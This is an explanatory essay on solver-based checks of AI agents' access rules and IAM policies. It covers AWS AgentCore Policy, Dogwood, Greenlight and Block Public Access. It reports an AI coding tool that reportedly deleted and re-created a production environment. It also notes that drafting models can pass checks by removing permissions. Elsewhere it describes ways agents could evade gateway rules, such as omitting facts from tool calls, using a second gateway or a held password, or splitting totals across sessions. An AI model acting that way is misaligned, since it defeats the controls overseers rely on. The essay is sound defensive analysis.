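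### From a sentence to a Cedar rule

AWS announced AgentCore Policy in December 2025 (AWS, *Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents*). It became generally available in thirteen AWS regions three months later (AWS, *Relevant News for N. Virginia*). An agent's tool calls pass through a gateway, which refuses any call that no rule permits. The rules are written in Cedar, the AWS policy language designed for analysis by a solver. An administrator can write Cedar directly or describe a rule in English.

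AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains how the English becomes a rule:

1. A language model translates the description into Cedar.
2. A program builds a schema from the descriptions of the agent's tools, and Cedar's validator checks the draft against it. A draft that mentions a tool or parameter that doesn't exist fails here.
3. Cedar Analysis, the solver-based step, turns each rule into a formula. It looks for rules that allow or deny everything, and for conditions that no request can meet.
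4. The findings guide the corrections to the draft.

The solver runs again when someone attaches the rules to a gateway. This time it examines the whole set, because two rules that look fine separately can cancel each other out. If it finds an error, the attachment fails and the author gets a description of the problem.

AWS's examples come from a shop whose agent handles refunds and discounts. The table shows three of them in the notation used for Zelkova's formulas.

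| Subject of the rule | What the draft contains | What the solver finds |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds for gold and platinum customers | (tier = Gold) ∧ (tier = Platinum) | the rule allows no request |
| Bulk discounts | (quantity ≥ 100) ∨ (quantity < 100) ∨ (tier = Platinum) | the rule allows every request |
| Refunds under $100 for gold customers | a second rule forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers | the second rule cancels the first |

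In the first row, the author wrote "and" instead of "or", a slip that people and models both make.

Cedar Analysis can also compare two versions of a set of rules. In AWS's example, a rule refuses the bulk discount on limited-edition products, and an edit limits that refusal to orders of more than 200 units. An order for 73 limited-edition units now gets the discount, even though the new text is longer and looks stricter. The comparison labels the discount rule "more permissive" and the refund rule "equivalent". AWS also offers this analysis as an open-source command-line tool, so a team can use it without AgentCore.

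### What these checks can't catch

The checks on a new draft don't need a reference policy, because they look for faults that hardly anyone would intend, such as a rule that can never apply. But they can miss a rule that differs from what the administrator asked for. If the administrator asks for a discount on orders of at least 50 items and the model writes 5, the draft passes because the rule allows some requests, refuses others, and doesn't contradict any other rule.

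The proofs, which AWS describes as identifying errors in the translation from English to Cedar, catch an error only when it makes a rule contradictory, redundant or always true. AutoCedar, by contrast, could catch a wrong number by comparing the draft with its approved limits.

Some findings will also be false alarms. For example, if a shop wants every customer to be able to look up its opening hours, a rule that always allows that action is correct.

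Another limit is that the model may supply some of the facts that a rule checks. The bulk discount rule in AWS's post depends on the customer's tier and on the types of product in the order. The tier comes from the customer's login token, which the model can't change, but the model writes the list of product types when it calls the tool. If the model leaves "limited edition" off the list, the rule permits the discount. The shop is then protected only if the discount tool looks up the products itself.

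### Rules about a sequence of actions

Cedar evaluates each request separately and gives the same answer to the same request, regardless of what happened before. A Cedar rule can limit each refund to $500, but an agent can still pay out $4,000 in ten refunds of $400 without breaking the rule.

In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an open-source language for writing rules that can depend on an agent's past actions. A rule can require approval before a payment, cap a running total, or stop an agent from contacting outsiders after it has read confidential data. AWS's *Temporal policies* states that Dogwood supports all existing Cedar policies and denies by default, as Cedar does. Teams can run a new rule in a log-only mode, which records what the rule would have decided without blocking anything.

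AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* announced that the AgentCore gateway enforces these rules. A model can also draft them. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* presents a tool that converts policy documents into Dogwood and describes the results as "syntactically and semantically correct". A validator can confirm the syntax, but whether the meaning is correct depends on what the document's author intended, which the document may not make clear.

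Some of the drafted rules can call Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a service that detects inappropriate content in free text. A solver can't prove that such a service classifies a message correctly, so any proof that relies on the classification holds only if the classification is right.

### Why order makes the proof harder

A solver checks a rule about one request by looking for a single set of values, but for a rule about a sequence of calls, it needs values for every call and has to track what each call changes. An agent with ten tools can make a million different sequences of six calls, even before counting different amounts and names, and it isn't limited to six calls.

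One method is to fix the number of calls, *k*, and write a copy of the variables for each. In outline, the formula is:

```
  record0 is empty
∧ call1 is allowed given record0  ∧  record1 = record0 + call1
∧ call2 is allowed given record1  ∧  record2 = record1 + call2
  ...
∧ recordk breaks the rule
```

If the formula has a solution, that solution is a counterexample that lists, in order, the calls that break the rule. If it has no solution, the solver has proved that no sequence of *k* calls breaks the rule, but a longer sequence still might.

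Induction can cover sequences of every length. Suppose the company wants total refunds to stay within $1,000, and the gateway allows a refund only if it would keep the total within that limit. If *t* is the total so far and *a* is the next refund, the solver has to prove two statements:

```
start:      (t = 0)  ⇒  (t ≤ 1000)
each step:  (t ≤ 1000) ∧ (t + a ≤ 1000)  ⇒  (new total ≤ 1000),
            where new total = t + a
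```

Both are true, so no number of refunds can exceed the limit. This case is easy because the limit itself holds after each step if it held before. Other rules need a stronger statement that holds from step to step and implies the rule. If a solver can't find one, it may be unable to determine whether the rule holds.

The proof also assumes that the gateway updates the total before it checks the next refund. Otherwise, if the limit is $1,000 and the total is $900, two $80 refunds requested at the same moment would each pass when checked against $900, and the total would reach $1,060. A Dogwood rule also uses only the history of the current *policy session*, so an agent could refund $900 in each of two sessions without breaking the limit.

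Wiggers points out in *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (InfoQ, 2026) that automated reasoning about Cedar relies on the same request always getting the same answer. Under a Dogwood rule, the answer can depend on what the agent did before. Enforcing such a rule is much easier than proving something about it. The gateway can enforce the refund limit just by adding up the refunds so far and comparing the total with $1,000. But to prove that a set of such rules never allows a forbidden action, a solver has to consider every sequence of actions the agent might take.

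By December, AWS was offering this harder kind of analysis. According to CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), Greenlight checks every possible order of tool calls. The article doesn't state which method Greenlight uses or whether it limits the length of the call sequences it checks. If it does, the result would cover only sequences up to that length.

### How Greenlight drafts and checks rules

AWS announced Greenlight at its annual conference (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*). Companies can state rules in ordinary language, and the service converts them into fixed controls (Lagonsin, 2026, *Amazon Web Services launches Greenlight for AI agents*). Greenlight can also start from material the company already has.

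According to *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026), the drafting model can use business data, procedures, security standards, operating manuals and logs of past tool calls. The team chooses the material and decides which tools and network destinations the agent may use. Developers can start the process from a coding assistant (Kiro, Claude Code or Codex) by typing `govern my agent`.

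Automated reasoning then checks for conflicts between the drafted rules and for ways the agent could reach resources outside its approved access. Before accepting a change, the team can see which scenarios and recorded calls it would block. The approved rules go to the AgentCore gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents, where the agent can't change them. Strands Box runs on Dogwood, and the gateway supports Dogwood too, so Greenlight's rules about past actions are probably written in it.

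The preview of blocked calls helps the team find necessary access that the new rule leaves out. If the log contains a monthly payment to a supplier and the rule would block it, the team finds out before the payment fails. As with IAM-PolicyRefiner, the log may not include rare but necessary actions, in which case the preview would not show that they are blocked.

A log can also make unauthorised access look normal. If an agent has read payroll files for months without permission, the drafting model may write a rule that allows this access. The solver would report a problem only if that rule conflicted with another rule or with the approved access.

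The same risk continues after deployment. Teams can give Greenlight records of recent activity, and it proposes updates for them to approve. CBINEWS reports that AWS expects agents to need less human help over time as a result. Each update could loosen the rules slightly and still look reasonable, so a reviewer who compares the new rules only with the previous version might miss the cumulative change. Occasionally comparing them with the first approved version would be a sensible precaution.

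AWS presents Greenlight as usable by developers with no training in automated reasoning, though they still need to know the business. Millward quotes AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, telling consulting partners that customers "need your help" to put the new tools in place, partly because the partners know the customers' industries.

### What a Greenlight verdict takes for granted

In CBINEWS, Frank Dickson, an analyst at Dickson Research, praised the page on limits in AWS's documentation for Greenlight. He says the page lists the assumptions behind each kind of result, down to how numbers are rounded, and identifies the checks that can end without an answer. The table applies four of the limits he describes, each to an invented case.

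| Result | Assumption | How the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never pays anyone before an identity check | tools report correctly what they did | the identity check returns "verified" for an impostor |
| Only managers can approve large refunds | the rules or the tool call identify the managers | the call gives the approver's name but not the job title |
| The agent never pays a banned supplier | the rule covers the spelling in the call | the rule bans `Acme Ltd` and the call names `ACME Limited` |
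| The agent has no route to the payroll | the agent uses the runtime and gateway named in the check | the agent can also use a second gateway |

The last row matters most for a company with many agents. Greenlight's access check covers only the runtime (the environment in which the agent runs) and gateway that the user specifies, so it doesn't rule out the agent reaching another gateway. An agent that holds a database password could also bypass the gateway. Shashi Bellamkonda, another analyst in the article, says that, in general, the protection depends on every relevant action going through the checkpoint.

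Dickson advises reading each result of the form "verified, provided that..." as a list of things the team must still confirm. In the first row of the table, that means testing the identity check by ordinary methods. Dickson also recommends giving every rule a named owner, starting new rules in log-only mode, and keeping a person involved in irreversible actions until the rules have proved reliable.

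Dickson doesn't say which checks can be inconclusive. Rules that add up amounts or refer to a long history are likely candidates, because proofs about sequences are difficult. A cautious team would treat an inconclusive check as a failed one, as S3 Block Public Access does when Zelkova returns "unknown".

These conditions also limit some of the claims made at the launch. Success in one scenario doesn't prove that a rule will hold in others. Wheatley reports AWS's view that a rule proved in one scenario can be trusted in all of them, so companies have to test each rule only once, but this wording gets the logic backwards. A solver's result also holds only while the rules and tools stay the same. If someone gives the agent a new tool for sending files, this may open a route that the earlier proof didn't consider.

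### Coding assistants that draft IAM policies

Greenlight's rules govern an agent's tool calls. An application that a coding assistant writes also needs IAM policies to use AWS services. In November 2025, AWS released IAM Policy Autopilot, a separate open-source tool that drafts these policies. It runs from the command line or as a tool that a coding assistant can call. It reads the source code, finds the calls to AWS services and writes a policy that allows them. For instance, if the code calls the S3 function `get_object`, the policy includes `s3:GetObject`. At its release, the tool did this by program analysis, without a solver.

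This approach works well for identifying required access, because the code shows what the program will try to do, but it can't determine whether the program *should* do it. If the assistant adds a line that reads the payroll, the analysis will include that permission. Once the policy is drafted, a team can submit it to `CheckNoNewAccess`, which uses a solver to check the policy against an upper limit that excludes the payroll.

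### Other vendors

Microsoft released an open-source Agent Governance Toolkit in April 2026. In CBINEWS, Dickson compares it with AgentCore Policy because both enforce rules on an agent's access to its tools. The article doesn't mention a solver in Microsoft's toolkit, so the comparison doesn't show that Microsoft checks rules for contradictions before they take effect.

AWS's press release *亚马逊云科技推出Amazon Greenlight 让企业真正信任AI Agent* calls Greenlight the first service of its kind. In Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*, two people at Amazon say they haven't seen anyone else offer the mathematical guarantee behind AgentCore Policy. Both claims come from the seller. The AgentCore Policy guarantee rests on proofs in Lean about the policy language, which support the solver's interpretation of a customer's rules but don't show that the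 rules are right.

Customers may also find it hard to switch vendors. AWS hasn't published terms for exporting Greenlight's rules to another vendor's product, according to Bellamkonda. Rules written in Cedar or Dogwood should be easier to move, since both languages are open source, but the new vendor would have to support the language.

### What anyone has measured

AWS states that the drafting loop in AgentCore Policy "significantly improves" accuracy, but its post gives no figures. AutoCedar has encouraging results from a similar loop, but they don't directly apply to AgentCore Policy because AutoCedar checks each draft against an approved target.

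In *Prove It, Part 2*, an AWS article for start-ups, Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues (2026) promise "full coverage at a fraction of the cost of manual QA". Coverage can be full only for the cases the formal rules describe. The cost comparison would also have to include the time people spend reviewing the drafted rules, which was the larger burden in the research systems.

Outsiders have had little time to test Greenlight. Delta Air Lines and the mortgage technology company LoanLogics plan to use it, and LoanLogics wants to check its agents against thousands of lenders' policies. Results from that project would be informative because the policies come from many agencies, investors and banks and may well conflict.

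Garman's main argument for Greenlight is a calculation, which Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, reports. If an agent makes an error in 0.1% of its steps, Garman said, it has about a 35% chance of getting through 1,000 steps correctly. The exact figure is slightly higher:

```
0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37
```

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a single error makes the whole job fail. Real agents can sometimes notice and correct a mistake, which would raise the figure.

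Rules can prevent only some of these errors. An agent that books a passenger on the wrong flight, at an allowed price and with the required approval, breaks no rule. If half the errors broke a rule and the gateway stopped all of those without causing the job to fail, the error rate would fall to 0.05% and the chance of success would rise to about 61%. If only a tenth of the errors broke a rule, the chance of success would rise to about 41%. Estimating the actual benefit would require running the same agents with and without the rules, and counting both the harmful actions stopped and the legitimate ones blocked.

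## Is the property to be proved simple and agreed?

The argument that cloud configurations are the clearest present case of proof applied to AI output has four premises:

1. The policy language has no loops, so a solver nearly always reaches an answer.
2. An administrator can write the property in the same language as the policy.
3. The verdict depends on the text of the draft, whoever or whatever wrote it.
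4. People agree on what the property should be.

The premises about loops, language and authorship hold up well, with small exceptions. Zelkova occasionally returns "unknown", and a reference policy can't express a rule about two requests taken together. Agreement is harder to establish because it varies by property, though "no public access" comes closest to being agreed.

### How AWS defines public access

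A solver needs a more exact definition of a public bucket than the one most people would give, which is that anyone can read it. D'Antoni and colleagues list three requirements for the definition that S3 Block Public Access uses. It has to match customers' intuitions and be mathematically precise. It also can't require extra information from the customer, because AWS wanted a setting that works with one click.

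That last requirement means AWS can't ask customers whom they trust, so it infers this from the policy. AWS's *Understanding S3 Block Public Access* explains which parts of a policy can show trust. A customer can trust account `111122223333`, because someone owns and controls it. Trusting everyone whose first name is Andrew would amount to public access, because nobody controls who has that name.

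Bouchet, Cook and colleagues (2020), in *Block Public Access*, call the resulting property *Trust Safety*. A policy has it if it allows access only to trusted principals. In outline, the solver looks for a request that satisfies this formula, and the policy is public if it finds one:

```
P ∧ ¬(the request comes from a trusted entity)
```

A trusted entity can be an account, an organisation, a private network or one of a few other things listed in AWS's documentation. The policy must identify it by a fixed value. According to AWS, limiting access to the network `vpc-91237329` makes a policy non-public, but limiting it to `vpc-*` doesn't, because a stranger's network would also match.

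The table shows how the definition applies to three policies from AWS's explanation.

| Who can read the files | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the organisation `o-12345678` | not public | one owner controls who belongs to it |
| Users named Alice, tagged "finance", in any organisation, with two-factor login, from the private address `10.20.30.40` | public | a stranger can arrange all of this |
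| Everyone, except that a Deny statement excludes requests from outside `o-12345678` | not public | the Deny removes all other access |

A stranger can meet the conditions in the policy for Alice by creating a user named Alice in his own account, adding the tag, setting up an organisation and giving one of his machines the right private address. Yet that policy looks far stricter than the one for the organisation, which could have hundreds of thousands of users.

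Bouchet and colleagues' tool removes the trusted access from a policy and keeps the remainder, which they call the *residual policy*. The tool can usually verify Trust Safety from the text of the residual policy, without a solver. This probably explains why so many policies in the 2024 timing test had the label "trivial".

Inferring trust from the policy can miss errors in AI drafts. If a drafting model gets one digit of a partner's account number wrong, the policy names a stranger's account as a fixed value, and the check accepts it. The small model in CloudFix made similar mistakes, sometimes replacing real principals with made-up ones. Access Analyzer would list the account as an outsider with access, but the owner would have to notice that the number was wrong.

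### Counting network addresses

Network addresses don't fit this definition neatly. A company may own a block as large as `19.0.0.0/8`, which has 16,777,216 addresses, and trust all of them. But there are only 256 blocks of that size, so a policy could list every one and open the bucket to the whole internet using only fixed values.

AWS therefore set a limit on the number of addresses. D'Antoni and colleagues define a policy as public if it still admits requests from more than 2²⁴ addresses, the size of one `/8` block, after the check has removed the trusted parts.

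One example is a bucket policy with four statements. The first gives access to a single AWS account, and the check removes that statement because AWS assigns account numbers. The other three allow users named Alice from `14.0.0.0/7`, allow users named Bob from `20.0.0.0/7`, and deny everyone from `14.0.0.0/8`. User names don't count as trusted, so the check has to count the addresses. It groups addresses that the policy treats the same way and tests one from each group.

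| Group | Addresses in the group | Does the policy allow any request? | Addresses counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| `14.0.0.0/8` | 16,777,216 | no, because of the Deny | 0 |
| `15.0.0.0/8` | 16,777,216 | yes, from Alice | 16,777,216 |
| `20.0.0.0/7` | 33,554,432 | yes, from Bob | 33,554,432 |

The total is 50,331,648, about three times the limit, so the policy is public.

The solver only has to decide whether the policy allows each group and add up numbers it already has, so it doesn't need to count solutions, which SMT solvers aren't built to do. Some solvers can't combine arithmetic with text, so the researchers also wrote a version without addition. It works out in advance which combinations of groups would exceed the limit. In the example, these are `20.0.0.0/7` alone, and `14.0.0.0/8` with `15.0.0.0/8`.

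The researchers chose one `/8` block as the limit after talking to customers, and they note that the limit could have any value. The table shows the verdict on four policies under AWS's limit and two invented limits. None of the policies has any other condition that shows trust.

| Addresses admitted | Number | Limit of 65,536 | AWS's limit of 16,777,216 | Limit of 67,108,864 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
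| `203.0.113.0/24` | 256 | not public | not public | not public |
| `19.0.0.0/8` | 16,777,216 | public | not public | not public |
| `19.0.0.0/8` and `198.51.100.7` | 16,777,217 | public | public | not public |
| `15.0.0.0/8` and `20.0.0.0/7` | 50,331,648 | public | public | not public |

Under AWS's limit, adding one address to `19.0.0.0/8` changes the verdict from "not public" to "public". The "not public" verdict also makes sense only if the bucket's owner controls that block. Otherwise, the policy lets in nearly 17 million addresses that belong to other people and still passes. A drafting model in a repair loop could produce such a policy if it responded to a finding that `0.0.0.0/0` is public by narrowing the range until the policy passed.

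AWS's documentation words the rule differently. It describes ranges broader than `/8` as public, which sounds like a limit on each range, not on the total. Under that reading, a policy with two separate `/8` blocks would be non-public, although its 33,554,432 addresses exceed the paper's limit. The documentation may just be less exact, but a customer who read only one of the two descriptions could predict the wrong verdict.

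The documentation has other special cases. An access point is a separate entrance to a bucket, with its own policy. A statement that allows requests through any of one account's access points counts as non-public in a bucket policy but public in an access point's policy. Few people would guess this from the ordinary meaning of "public", though AWS may have good reasons for it.

The proof is still exact for the definition AWS chose, but these details show that the property became simple for customers because AWS had already made the difficult decisions.

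### Buckets that should be public

There is good evidence that most customers want the property. In April 2023, AWS began turning on Block Public Access for every new bucket, a default that would have been hard to keep if many customers needed open buckets. AWS explained that most uses don't require public access.

Some buckets are meant to be public, such as those that hold website pages. In its documentation, AWS tells the owners of these buckets to adjust the settings. If an administrator asks for a public website, a draft that opens the bucket is correct even though it fails the check. "No public access" is therefore an agreed rule for private data, but someone still has to decide which data is private.

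### "No new access" keeps old mistakes

"No new access" means exactly that the draft policy P allows nothing that the reference policy R refuses. This definition requires no threshold or list of trusted entities.

However, the result is only as good as R. Suppose the bucket's current policy mistakenly lets the intern read the payroll. An administrator asks a drafting model to tidy the policy, and the model preserves the mistake. The check passes because the intern's access isn't new. It would also pass if the model removed the mistake, so the result doesn't help the administrator choose the better draft.

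The check also rejects some drafts that do what the administrator asked. If the task is to give a new role access to the reports, any correct draft must allow something that the old policy refused. The team can then approve the exception by hand or compare the draft with a broader upper limit. Either way, people have to decide how much access is acceptable.

Access can also grow without any change to the policy. If both versions admit everyone in `o-12345678`, the solver finds them equivalent. The company might then buy another firm and add its accounts to the organisation, which could let thousands more people read the files. The property "no new access" would still hold, because the policy allows the same requests as before, even though more people can make them.

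### What least privilege leaves open

Least privilege is probably the most common goal in access control. AWS describes it as limiting users to "the minimum necessary access that they require". It looks easy to write as a formula, where N stands for the requests a program needs to make:

```
least privilege:   P ⇔ N
```

The difficulty is that nothing in the policy determines N. In *What TLA+ can and can't check*, Wayne (2026) makes the general point about TLA+, a language for specifying complex software designs: "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify".

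A team could take N from a log of past requests, from the program's code or from the administrator. These sources would give three different answers if, for example, `report-builder` read the quarterly reports every week and the payroll once a year, and its code contained an old, unused function for deleting files.

| Source of N | Read quarterly reports | Read payroll | Delete files |
|---|---|---|---|
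| Three months of logs | needed | not needed | not needed |
| The program's code | needed | needed | needed |
| The administrator | needed | needed | not needed |

A solver could prove that a draft matches any row of this table. Each resulting policy could arguably be called least privilege, but the policy from the logs will break the program at the next payroll run, and the policy from the code lets an attacker who takes over the program delete files.

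Asking the administrator gives the best answer here, but an administrator may not know everything a large program does. Better code analysis can help, but no algorithm can always tell whether a program will ever make a given request. Such an algorithm could also tell whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible. The policy language has no loops, but least privilege also depends on the program, and programs do have them.

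Even with a complete list of needs, people would still disagree about how tight a policy should be. The tightest policy for today's work names only the ten files now in the bucket. But it would stop `report-builder` from reading the report that arrives tomorrow, so most administrators would accept `example-reports/*` even though it allows more.

### The policy that denies everything

A drafting model can satisfy every upper limit by granting nothing. The formula for a policy that denies every request is simply "false", and this is what happens when a solver substitutes it into the three custom policy checks and into a check for the required access L:

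```
P                                                        = false
no new access:        P ∧ ¬R                             = false
access not granted:   P ∧ (a is listed) ∧ (r is listed)  = false
no public access:     P ∧ (request from the public)      = false

required access:      L ∧ ¬P                             = L
```

No request can satisfy "false", so all three custom checks return PASS. Only the check for required access fails, because the policy wrongly refuses every request in L.

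Removing an Allow statement can never turn a PASS into a FAIL on a check that sets an upper limit on access. A drafting model that sees only the results of such checks can therefore always succeed by removing permissions until the draft passes. This can happen without a deliberate strategy, because the loop accepts the first draft that passes.

A small example shows how much freedom an upper limit leaves. In the earlier bucket of ten files, the intended policy allows 18 requests, ten by `report-builder` and eight by the intern. If the only rule is that a draft must allow nothing else, it can include or leave out each of the 18:

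```
upper limit only:                                  2^18 = 262,144 acceptable results
upper limit, and report-builder reads ten files:   2^8  =     256
upper and lower limits both equal to the 18:       2^0  =       1
```

The solver would accept all 262,144 results in the first line, including the one in which nobody can read anything. Requiring that `report-builder`'s ten requests be allowed leaves 256 results, which differ only in which of the eight files the intern can read.

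The need for a lower limit on access weakens the claim that the property is agreed. AWS could write one definition of "public" for millions of customers because those customers mostly want to keep out the same people. The access a program requires differs from program to program, so no vendor can define it once for everyone. AWS could define it for GuardDuty because GuardDuty is an AWS service and AWS knows which permissions it needs.

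### From English to a formula

When the administrator states a rule in English and a model translates it into logic, the translation may be wrong. André Platzer, a computer scientist who works on proofs about systems such as cars and aircraft, raised this objection to Greenlight, arguing that one can never be sure informal English was turned into the right formula.

Suppose the administrator writes, "Only `report-builder` and the intern may read files from the office network." The sentence has at least two readings:

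```
A:   P  ⇒  (p = report-builder ∨ p = intern) ∧ (request from the office)
B:   P ∧ (request from the office)  ⇒  (p = report-builder ∨ p = intern)
```

Under reading A, nobody may read the files from anywhere else. Under reading B, the rule doesn't cover requests from elsewhere, so a policy that lets a stranger read `q3.pdf` from home satisfies it. Neither formula contradicts itself, so a search for conflicts would flag neither. A solver can compare one formula with another, but no proof can show that a formula matches the English sentence, because the sentence isn't a formula.

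Frank Dickson, the analyst in CBINEWS, similarly says that mathematics can show that a company's rulebook is consistent but not that it is right. He adds that the rules often exist only in old folders, in the memories of a few long-serving employees, or as exceptions that nobody wrote down. Shashi Bellamkonda, the other analyst in the article, expects the security, legal, communications and finance departments all to want a say. Finance can set a limit on refunds, but an instruction to use good judgment with upset customers still needs a person to interpret it, and people disagree about such rules before anyone translates them.

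People can review the formula, as they do for each part of AutoCedar's target. This is more practical in a language such as Cedar, which AWS designed to be readable. But wrong targets still caused most of AutoCedar's failures in one test, and people in the PolicySummarizer study often got the hardest part of a review wrong when they worked without the tool. Review is useful, but a reviewer's approval is weak evidence that they understood the formula.

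Examples are easier to judge. A solver can search for a request on which readings A and B differ, and the administrator can then answer a question such as "Should a stranger at home be able to read `q3.pdf`?" The answer rules out reading B, and the administrator needs no knowledge of logic to give it. One well-chosen question can reveal more than many random tests, because the solver searches only for requests on which the readings differ. But this method can't help if nobody has proposed the right reading. If the model offers two formulas that share a mistake, no request on which they differ will reveal it.

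Another approach doesn't require users to state the property in English. Gacek points out in *Access Control Verification for Everyone* that few customers know how to specify a security property formally. Access Analyzer instead shows customers the existing access so that they can identify which of it they intend. For example, it can report that anyone on the internet can read a bucket without having to interpret a phrase like "only from the office network". AWS's *Reviewing bucket access using IAM Access Analyzer for S3* describes a summary that shows owners which of their buckets are public or shared with other accounts, so they don't have to inspect the policies region by region.

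Listing who has access is the best of the replies for finding excess access, since owners can usually spot someone who shouldn't be on the list more easily than they can write a rule for who should be excluded. It is less useful for finding missing access. If `report-builder` should be able to read the payroll but can't, it won't be on the list, and the owner will notice only if they remember to look for it.

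None of these methods refutes Platzer's objection, because each ends with a person's judgment rather than a proof. But the objection applies more to some properties than to others. AWS translated "public" into logic once, and specialists and customers have had years to find mistakes in that translation. Greenlight's drafting model makes a new translation for each company's rules, and often only that company will review it.

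### The Cost Explorer outage

An AWS outage in December 2025 is a real failure on which to test these properties. It affected Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, in one region of mainland China. It reportedly lasted about 13 hours (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1442*, 2026).

The cause is disputed. The Financial Times, citing Amazon employees, reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* repeats the newspaper's account that Kiro decided to "delete and re-create the environment". Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer had used a role with "broader permissions than expected".

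If Amazon's explanation is right, a check on the role's policy might have prevented the outage. The result would have depended on the property.

| Property | Would a check have flagged the role? |
|---|---|
| No public access | no, because the engineer worked for Amazon |
| No new access since the last version | only if a recent edit had made the role too broad |
| No permission to delete production systems | yes, if the list of forbidden actions included the right ones |
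| Least privilege | only if someone had written down what the role needed |

The most useful property would have been a ban on specific destructive actions. For example, a team could submit the role's policy to `CheckAccessNotGranted` with `cloudformation:DeleteStack`, the action that deletes everything built from a CloudFormation template. But the reports don't name the operations Kiro used, and an agent can also delete an environment piece by piece, using actions that a short list would miss. Amazon hasn't published the role's policy either, so nobody outside the company can run the check.

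The phrase "broader permissions than expected" suggests that someone had an idea of what the role should allow. A solver could have compared the role with that expectation if someone had written it as a reference policy. Amazon doesn't mention one in its statement.

Employees also said, according to Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems*, that Amazon's AI tools receive the same permissions as the person operating them. No check on that policy would solve this problem, because the principal *p* in the policy's formula has the same value whether the engineer or Kiro makes the request. Unless another detail in the request distinguishes them, the policy can't let the engineer delete an environment and forbid Kiro to do it. Giving the tool its own role would let a team set a separate, lower limit for it.

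The employees also said that the engineers involved hadn't needed a second person's approval, which is normally required. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. A reference policy can't express that rule, because it involves the actions of two people. If the engineer's job included deleting and rebuilding the environment, the role would have passed even a perfect check for least privilege. The mistake would then have been the decision to delete the environment at that moment.
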